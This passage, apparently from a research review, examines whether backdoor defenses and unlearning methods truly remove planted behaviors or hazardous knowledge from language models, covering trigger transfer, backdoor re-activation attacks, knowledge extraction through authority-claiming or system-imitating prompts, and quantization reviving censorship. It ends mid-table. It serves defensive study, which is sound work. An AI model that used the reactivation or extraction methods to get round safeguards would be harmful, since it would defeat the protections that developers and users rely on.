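CROW also made a clean Llama-2-7B harder to jailbreak. At a high α, an automated attack succeeded 29% of the time, down from 63%. This suggests that CROW makes models less sensitive to strange inputs in general. That is useful, but a user can't tell from a change in behavior after treatment whether the model had a backdoor.

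### Planting backdoors in order to remove others

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) first add two backdoors of their own to the suspect model. Both triggers produce the same harmless stock answer, and an extra loss pulls their final-layer activations together. They then train the model to answer normally when either trigger appears. In their experiments, the final-layer activations for the attacker's trigger ended up close to those for the new ones, and the second round of training largely disabled the attacker's backdoor too.

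| Model | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Planting and removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Each figure is an average over three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). Lin and colleagues think that the new stock answer overwrites the attacker's, and they have some evidence from a Qwen model. Before they planted their own triggers, disabling a single attention head in the layer most important to the attacker's trigger reduced that trigger's success by about 40% on average. Afterwards, its most important layer was the 4th instead of the 18th, and disabling one head there reduced its success by about 94%. The 4th layer was also the most important one for the new triggers, which suggests that the attacker's trigger had come to rely on the same parts of the model as they did.

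The main experiments used a narrow task, labeling the sentiment of film reviews, for which the user had clean examples. In a general-purpose model, a planted behavior can differ from the user's own backdoors in many more ways.

### Which removals carry over

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied when removing one backdoor also removes another. They used eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words, in four classes. Two switch the text to French or German, two make it strongly positive or negative, two output a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two put everything in capitals or lower case.

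The six models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Gaperon is a French-English family whose developers planted harmless language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues planted the other backdoors with 50 steps of further pretraining.

The training to remove a backdoor ran for 20 steps on web text, with 1,024 samples per step. In 1% of the samples, or about 200 in total, the trigger appeared and the text continued as normal. A control model had the same training without the triggered samples, and its backdoors kept working as before. So if removing one backdoor weakened another, ordinary forgetting was not the reason.

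In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Suppression also worked in the other direction, from language backdoors to letter-case ones. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both, even though the language backdoors dated from pretraining and the lower-case one was added later. The treated models did about as well as the control on general-ability benchmarks.

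To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare how much two removals change each part of a model. Take texts that contain the trigger of backdoor b. For each part ℓ, which is an attention head or a layer's block of neurons, they compute the average change caused by removing some backdoor j:

d_j(ℓ) = the mean of 1 − cos(activation before removal, activation after removal)

The Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD, between the removal of another backdoor b′ and the removal of b itself is then

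CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|.

Suppose a model has three parts, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing a fixed sentence changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the distance is 0.8. Before any removal training, all the changes are zero and the distance is 1.0.

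A low CASD went with a low attack success rate. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means perfect agreement in order, averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, since a backdoor kept working as CASD shrank and then failed quite suddenly.

This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. Once the model stops switching to French, its activations on texts with the French trigger will probably resemble those after the proper removal, whatever stopped the switching. Many of the data points are also successive steps of the same training runs. And CASD measures how much each part changed but not in which direction, so two quite different changes can have a distance of zero. In any case, a user can't compute the distance to an unknown backdoor, because this requires its trigger.

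The fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average success rate stayed near 100% after backdoors from the other classes were removed, and the distances stayed large. Removing one fixed-sentence backdoor didn't reliably remove the other either, although it weakened some backdoors in other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style, but they did not test this. Backdoors with fixed outputs are not always this hard to remove. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the attacker's backdoor added "Aha" to the start of the answer, and their method worked on phrase triggers like the one in that example. Their own planted backdoors also gave a fixed answer, which may have helped.

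All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore three strange words in a row. Bouger and colleagues tried changing the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of pair, but one pair is too few to tell whether that or the difference in form was the cause.

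Bouger and colleagues propose that developers use this transfer by planting harmless backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had added. Someone who downloads a finished model could do the same. The Gaperon result supports this second use, because the lower-case backdoor, added later, helped remove backdoors that other people had already planted. The procedure also takes little enough compute to try with several kinds of backdoor.

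It can't certify the result, though, because the user can confirm only that their own triggers no longer work, which is little evidence about an unknown one. If an attacker had planted the name-sentence backdoor and the user had chosen the lower-case one, the user's test would have shown complete success while the attacker's backdoor still worked nearly every time. Bouger and colleagues also note that an attacker could design a backdoor far from the usual removals.

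### Where backdoors sit

If backdoors occupied a few parts of a model that did nothing else, a user could cut those parts out. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, an earlier version of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, looked for such parts among the attention heads. They ran the model on a clean prompt x, replaced one head's output with its average over triggered prompts, and measured

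effect = P(y | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n),

where y is the planted answer and n is its length in tokens. They then set the outputs of the heads with the largest effects to zero and tested the trigger again. Removing 32 heads means removing about 3% of them.

| Model | Planted behavior | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mislabeling news | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
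| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Answering harmful requests | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabeling news | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answering harmful requests | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Yu and colleagues report that removing 3% of the heads cuts the success rate by over 90%, but this is true in only two of the six cases. The fixed refusals again proved hard to remove, and even these figures may overstate how well the method works, because a check for one exact sentence misses a refusal worded slightly differently. The method also needs triggered prompts to find the heads, so it can't remove an unknown backdoor by itself.

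Some backdoors also use parts that the model needs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied the language-switching backdoors in Gaperon models of 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. It compared the heads that process the trigger with the heads that normally encode which language the model is writing in, and found a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) between 0.18 and 0.43. At that level of overlap, two groups of 20 heads would share roughly 6 to 12. Removing the heads that process the trigger would therefore probably damage the model's ordinary handling of language.

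A trigger can share heads with ordinary French and still look different inside the model, because one head can read and write along many directions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model and found that its signal traveled in a subspace separate from the one the model normally uses to track language. A search of the middle layers for something French-like would therefore miss it.

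The signal is easier to see near the output, but less useful there. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the same kind of backdoor. A late-layer feature can score highly just because it helps the model write French, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. A user who edits the highest-scoring features might therefore damage the model's French and leave the trigger working through other parts of the model.

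### Waking up a purified model

A purified model can pass every test with the original trigger and still contain the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that backdoors still existed in defended models, and that an attacker could make them work again by altering the trigger, without changing the weights. It considered attackers who have the defended model's weights, attackers who can only query the model, and attackers who have neither kind of access but can imitate the defense on their own copies. The last case is worrying for open-weight models, because whoever planted the backdoor has the original weights and can apply any published defense to them.

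Its query-based attack extends a technique for changing images by tiny amounts. An attacker can change text only by whole tokens, so the result applies to language models by analogy. An altered trigger might also fool a model that never had the backdoor, so a clean model is an important control here too. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also describes the safety these defenses provide as superficial.

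Later work partly supports these warnings, since a little retraining restored backdoors in the pruned image and text models. The main results for BEEAR, CROW and both planting methods come from running the original triggers on the treated models, so they don't show whether these methods remove backdoors or only suppress them.

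## What unlearning research shows about recovery

Researchers who study unlearning have done the most careful work on whether an edit removes something from a model or only suppresses it. They want a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or the personal details of someone who wants them deleted. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen material. Retraining from scratch without the material would achieve this, but it is very expensive for a large model, so researchers try to edit the trained model instead.

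A fact is much easier to test than a hidden agenda. It has a right answer, the tester knows what to ask, and the question needs no trigger. If common unlearning methods leave even facts recoverable, a user should doubt that an edit has removed a planted behavior that nobody has identified.

The analogy between facts and backdoors is limited, because knowing something is not the same as being disposed to act on it. A model can know how to write insecure code and do so only when someone asks for an example. A backdoor adds a rule about when to use that knowledge, and a user could in principle remove the rule without removing the knowledge. Pretraining data also typically repeats a fact many times in different wordings, while a planted behavior may come from one short fine-tuning run. Recovery rates for facts are therefore not estimates of recovery rates for backdoors.

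### How unlearning lowers a test score

The user starts with a forget set, which contains the material to erase, and usually a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. It raises the loss on the forget set:

θ′ = θ + η g_forget.

The loss on a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it has no upper limit, and gradient ascent can keep going until it ruins the model. Gradient difference therefore minimizes

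−L_forget + α L_retain,

where α sets how strongly the retain set holds the model in place. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, instead makes the push fade. It minimizes the average of

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a text in the forget set, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a constant. With β = 1, NPO starts out pushing as hard as gradient ascent, but once p has fallen to 1% of p₀, it pushes only about 2% as hard.

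Other methods scramble the residual stream when the forbidden subject comes up. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. If h(x) is the stream at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the same stream before unlearning, u is a random direction and c is a large number, RMU minimizes

‖h(x_forget) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖².

The stream then moves toward the same meaningless point for every question on the subject. The later layers receive little usable information, so the model scores about 25% on a four-option test, the same as guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breaking, a similar method, as training LoRA adapters that make the activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones.

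Gradient ascent and RMU can both lower the score without deleting anything. Gradient ascent could make a right answer improbable by changing only the last few layers, and RMU could work by making the model add a large vector when it detects the subject. General damage to the model can also lower the score. After aggressive unlearning, one model in *ShadowBench* (2026) could no longer connect facts about people related to the erased subject and wrote repetitive, meaningless text.

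### Retraining on some of the erased facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had recorded that, the original weights would have been slightly different. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which year was in the data.

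Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment on Llama 3 8B. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. They tried to choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. If the model gets the held-out facts right again, the retraining has presumably undone a general suppression. They measured

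recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

When unlearning lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% for gradient difference, for RMU and for a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on historical dates.

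The 88% slightly overstates the share of knowledge that survived, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%, which is 83% of the original's lead over guessing. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of about 31%.

Deeb and Roger also tested the method itself, using invented birthdays that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. After the usual retraining, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, so retraining taught it very little about them. To create a model that certainly still contained the birthdays, they taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to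 83%. The test can therefore detect suppressed facts, at least of this kind, and rarely detects facts that aren't there.

When Deeb and Roger planted the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, RMU again left them recoverable. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This is the most hopeful result for removing planted behaviors, since many backdoors also come from fine-tuning.

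This result warrants caution. It comes from a single dataset, and the researchers had a complete list of the planted facts, which a user with an unknown backdoor does not have. In the pirate experiments, backdoors planted by fine-tuning also returned after treatments that seemed to have worked. A low recovery rate does not prove removal either, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, if a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

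### Inside 23 unlearned models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked for suppressed knowledge in public models that other researchers had already put through unlearning. The unlearning was meant to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The study also examined how neurons can help auditors find hidden behaviors.

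Researchers usually score such a test by the letter the model chooses. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% by this measure, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

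A model that had never learned any cybersecurity might also rank some right answers first, because test writers sometimes make them longer or more specific than the wrong ones. But Shone and Dunlap also found that, in several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. If so small a change can reverse the suppression, a user might reverse it by accident. For example, rounding the weights to save memory can bring unlearned knowledge back.

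凤凰网 describes two ways the models suppressed answers. In those treated with gradient ascent, NPO, a simpler variant called SimNPO, or TAR (a method designed to resist retraining), the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then be suppressed near the output. Neurons that respond to all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR. So these methods blocked the answers partly through neurons that aren't specific to hacking.

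In other models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap call this a "backdoor"-like mechanism. The comparison is apt because the subject triggers a planted behavior, which is to give bad answers. Unlearning had added this conditional behavior instead of deleting the knowledge. The models that looked most successful under letter scoring worked this way.

Because the researchers knew the trigger, they could apply direction ablation. Cybersecurity questions shifted the residual stream of the unlearned models in a common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This suggests that 14 is an undercount, because a model can contain most of the answers even if it ranks the right one first on fewer than half of the questions.

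*Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* describes a similar test, this time on biology. It used versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. The direction to remove was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on biology text.

| Method | After unlearning | Best score after removing a direction | Share of the loss recovered |
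|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

The score for NPO is hard to interpret because that model writes incoherent text. These are also the best scores found for each method, so a direction chosen in advance might do worse. The low score for IDK-AP could mean that it removed more knowledge, or just that its suppression doesn't lie along one direction.

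The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), helps explain why unlearning methods suppress facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to the news site 凤凰网. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. It had lost the fact but kept enough related information to make a plausible guess.

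A single neuron can also help recall several facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" when the model recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Deleting the neuron to remove knowledge of the tool could therefore weaken an answer about the Bible. Training with a retain set penalizes such damage, so it can lower the loss more easily by creating a switch that responds to the whole subject than by making thousands of separate deletions.

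Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that erased knowledge is often recoverable partly because unlearning methods tend to overlook the embedding layer. If they are right, a backdoor triggered by a rare word may be recoverable for the same reason, since the word's embedding could carry part of the association between the word and the behavior it triggers.

### Recovery by asking differently

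Some recovery tests keep the weights fixed and change only the questions. Microsoft published one such stress test in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft report the full results in their paper.

The researchers used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of it, then used four methods to make the model unlearn two of the authors, who account for 40 questions. A standard score called forget quality compares the unlearned model with a model trained without those authors, and values near 1 mean that the two models behave alike. A second language model wrote prompts to extract the unlearned answers and revised the prompts that failed. A third model rated how much of each answer had leaked, from 0 to 1, and any rating above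 0.2 counted as a successful extraction.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful extraction |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The prompts extracted nearly as much from the unlearned models as from the model without unlearning. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions worked at least 82.5% of the time, while multiple-choice versions worked 45% to 70% of the time.

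These numbers probably overstate how much the models retained. A person who checked ten of the answers agreed with the judge on only seven, and in two of the three disagreements the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues also compare the unlearned models with the model before unlearning. A comparison with a model never trained on the two authors would be more informative, because some answers can be guessed. In their main example, the prompt asked for the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the model correctly answered Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name.

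Translating the questions into seven other languages extracted far less, with 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. But this part of the study used a different measure, word overlap with a reference answer, which may have missed some leaks. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference was in English, a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese would have had almost no overlap. The rates were 10% for German and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

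Ordinary use can also bring back supposedly forgotten facts. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, whereas deployed models usually sample from several likely tokens. *Leak@k* found that sensitive information resurfaced under normal sampling with almost all existing unlearning methods. If a fact appears in a proportion p of samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent samples is

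1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent sample has a p = 2% chance of revealing the fact, the chance that at least one of k = 50 samples reveals it is about 64%, even though greedy decoding might never produce it. A company that relied on greedy decoding to check for a planted behavior could likewise miss it.

*ShadowBench* gives the example of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. After researchers made it unlearn Elon Musk, it did badly on direct questions about him. But when a puzzle described him without naming him, the model identified him in its reasoning and used this to solve the puzzle. The unlearning had apparently weakened the link from his name to the facts about him more than the link from those facts to his name.

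### Does the test teach the answer?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a recovery test may itself teach the model the information it then detects. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other authors. The model could not have known anything about these people, so it must have learned regularities in the questions, such as a link between names and birthplaces.

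They raise a similar concern about prompts. One common attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Each answer on a four-option test takes two bits to record, so 55% of the answers to a 1,300-question biology test amount to about 1,430 bits. The string could in principle contain all of those answers.

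This argument shows only what would fit in the string. The attack searches with fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. A second experiment is more persuasive. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test itself, then used the copy and seven questions to find a string. Adding this string to the original model's prompts raised its score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied information, as Feng and colleagues believe, or just helped the model use information it already had. Either way, a higher score after such a search does not prove that unlearning left the knowledge in place.

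Results also depend on how the test is scored. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model got 53.9% on the biology test when it had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Retraining also restored the letter score more fully than the score based on answer text, especially after NPO. But in the 23 cybersecurity models, scoring by answer text detected knowledge that scoring by letter had missed. A low score in one format therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, which is a reason to test several formats.

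The recovery tests are not equally open to the objection:

| Test | What the tester supplies | Could this account for the recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, facts from pretraining | 628 other facts | Perhaps a small part |
| Deeb and Roger, invented birthdays | Other birthdays | No, a model that never knew them stayed near chance |
| Shone and Dunlap, ranking the answers | Nothing | No, though some answers may be guessable |
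| Shone and Dunlap, removing a direction | One direction for all questions | Very unlikely |
| Shone and Dunlap, resetting neurons | A small part of the original model | Possibly for a few facts |
| Gupta and colleagues | Prompts revised after failures | Partly, because some answers are guessable |
| *Leak@k* | Repeated attempts | No, but lucky guesses become more common |

For facts from pretraining, the ideal control would be a model never trained on them, but Deeb and Roger had no such version of Llama 3. The birthdays partly provide this control. They remained highly recoverable after RMU, while a model that had never learned them reached only 31.2%, so the knowledge RMU suppressed must still have been in the weights.

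An experiment by Łucki and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues cite, is also hard to explain by re-teaching. RMU had lowered a model's score on the biology test from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of separate questions, though they might teach it how to approach the test.

Removing a direction is convincing for another reason. A direction has thousands of components, so it could carry a lot of information. But researchers calculate it from an average over many questions, and nothing in the calculation rewards right answers, so it is very unlikely to encode the correct choice for each question. The objection therefore weakens the Microsoft figures and the attacks that search for a string, but not the main finding that common unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without removing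 it.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack may add, and they suggest a stricter measure based on memorization. If a short prompt makes an unlearned model reproduce a much longer passage word for word, the passage must have come from the weights. A negative result is inconclusive, since a model can retain a fact without being able to reproduce the text it came from.

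### Models that never saw the material

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents with a list of keywords and, in some versions, used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities.

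O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

The filtered models started without knowledge of this subject and did not learn it quickly when retrained. So when an unlearned model recovers after a handful of examples, it probably still had the knowledge. Comparing a treated model with one that never had the backdoor would be just as useful.

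The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, but they could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for example in web search results. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. A planted disposition could work the same way. A model with a rule to follow instructions from a certain source needs no harmful knowledge in its weights, because the source can supply it when needed.

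Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. A developer can use it against poisoned text from outsiders, but only if the filter can detect that text. Poisoned text can be harder to detect than dangerous biology, which has a recognizable vocabulary, because a poisoned document might contain only an ordinary file path, like the trigger in Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. A developer that planted the agenda itself has no reason to filter it out.

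### Unlearning poisoned data

Removing the effects of data poisoning is the unlearning task closest to removing a hidden agenda, because the data to be unlearned taught the model to misbehave. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether practical unlearning methods could undo several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models. The methods failed, even though such tests supply the poisoned examples to unlearn, which the user of a downloaded model doesn't have.

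A model with a single weight w shows one reason this is difficult. Suppose clean training would leave w at 0, the loss on the poisoned data is (w − 1)², and poisoning has moved w to 0.9. The gradient there is −0.2, so gradient ascent moves w down toward 0, as intended. But the gradient at 0 is −2, so gradient ascent keeps moving w past 0, and faster than before. If poisoning had taken w slightly past 1, gradient ascent would have moved it in the wrong direction from the start. The poisoned data determines which changes make the model fit that data worse, but not what weights clean training would have produced.

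Retain examples can help only if the clean and poisoned models behave differently on them. With a backdoor, the models differ on prompts that contain the trigger, and a retain set of ordinary text has no such prompts. Bouger and colleagues found that training the model to respond normally to triggered prompts works better, at least on the surface, but this requires knowing the trigger.

*RESTOR* makes a related distinction between forgetting what bad data taught a model and restoring what the model knew before, which it calls restorative unlearning. Suppose someone has trained a purchasing assistant to prefer one supplier. If unlearning makes the assistant unlikely to name that supplier, the bias seems to disappear, but the assistant may now reject the supplier even when the supplier has the best offer. A test that only counts biased recommendations would score this as a complete success.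 To check whether the assistant's judgment is back to normal, the user has to know what it would have recommended without the bad data.

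## Ordinary changes that bring a behavior back or switch one on

A good test result holds for the weights the user tested, but companies often change a model again before they use it. They round the weights to save memory, delete some of them to reduce the computation the model needs, or fine-tune it for a new task. These changes can bring back a behavior that someone had trained away. A malicious developer can also prepare a model so that one of these changes switches a behavior on.

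### An uncensored model that refused again

In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove the Chinese Communist Party's censorship. The censorship is in R1's weights, so running R1 outside DeepSeek's app does not avoid it. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, has a milder form of it. *R1dacted* (2025) gave V3 10,030 prompts that tend to bring out censorship in R1, and V3 censored its answers to 1,344 of them (13%).

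According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity built a classifier to recognize prompts about roughly 300 censored topics and trained R1 on 40,000 prompts. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the full model, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitized answer.

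Perplexity also released a 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama. *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives a censorship score of 80.53 before the training and 0.2 after it. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed within half a point of the original model's. The training seemed to have removed the censorship and changed nothing else.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) then examined the 70B version with a method that needs no list of topics in advance. They wrote the first words of the model's reasoning, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. They used each topic it named to start another list. Separately, the model wrote six requests about each topic and tried to answer them. A topic counted as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. On Tulu 3, an open model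 whose safety training data is public, the method found 31 of 36 refused topics within 1,000 prompts.

When Rager and colleagues rounded R1 1776's weights from 16 bits to 8, the model refused ten groups of topics, none of which it had refused before. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit model ended its reasoning without writing anything and said it could not answer. In one test set, 96% of refusals by DeepSeek's own 70B model also came with cut-off reasoning. The 8-bit model therefore seems to have returned to the old censorship instead of developing a new fault.

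Perplexity's customers got the censored version. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the production service ran the quantized model, although the developers had evaluated the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. It is only partly fair for Rager and colleagues to present the case as a success for open-ended searching over a fixed benchmark, because the unquantized 16-bit model passed their search on these topics too. Perplexity's benchmark probably gave the right result for the weights it tested, which were not the weights the company served.

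### How rounding undoes an edit

A simple way to quantize a block of weights to N bits is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block and Δ is the step between neighboring values on the grid. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.8/8 = 0.1. Suppose an edit moves another weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so rounding removes the edit. At 8 bits the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625. The original value rounds to 0.51875 and the edited one to 0.5375, so nearly all of the edit remains.

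Rounding can also enlarge an edit. A change from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the boundary at 0.55, so on the coarse grid the weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times the intended change. If weights lie evenly between grid values, an edit of size δ (smaller than Δ) crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ and then moves the weight by Δ. The average change after rounding is

(δ/Δ) · Δ = δ.

Rounding keeps the average size of the edit, but it replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones in arbitrary places. The errors largely cancel and the edit still works if it pushes many weights across a rounding boundary, but if very few cross, most neurons lose the edit completely.

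In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how small such edits are. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn a set of news articles by gradient ascent with a retain set. The average weight changed by about 0.00003, while the step between 4-bit values was 0.268, so only about one weight in 9,000 should cross a rounding boundary. A neuron in this model reads 4,096 numbers from the residual stream, so most neurons would read it exactly as before. At 8 bits, the step is 16 times smaller, so about seven of a neuron's 4,096 weights would cross a boundary.

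Mishra and Mehreen found that more than 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. This doesn't prove the two quantized models behave alike, because 0.1% of 7 billion weights is still 7 million. Many grids used in practice are also finer than theirs, because they fit a separate step size to each small block of weights.

A commenter on the forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggested that rounding erased Perplexity's training in this way, because the training may have changed the weights by less than the rounding step. The post suggests instead that the model had learned a fragile way of not refusing, which numerical errors from rounding broke. A third suggestion is that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so quantizing brought back something like its original state. That doesn't fit the 70B version well,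 since it is a fine-tuned Llama. All three are guesses, but someone could test the first by quantizing both DeepSeek's 70B model and Perplexity's and counting how many weights come out equal.

### Unlearned text after quantization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first measured how much unlearned material returns. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels and made it unlearn them. They then gave it the beginnings of passages from the novels and scored how closely its continuations matched the real text, with 100 for a perfect match.

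| Model | 16-bit or higher | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
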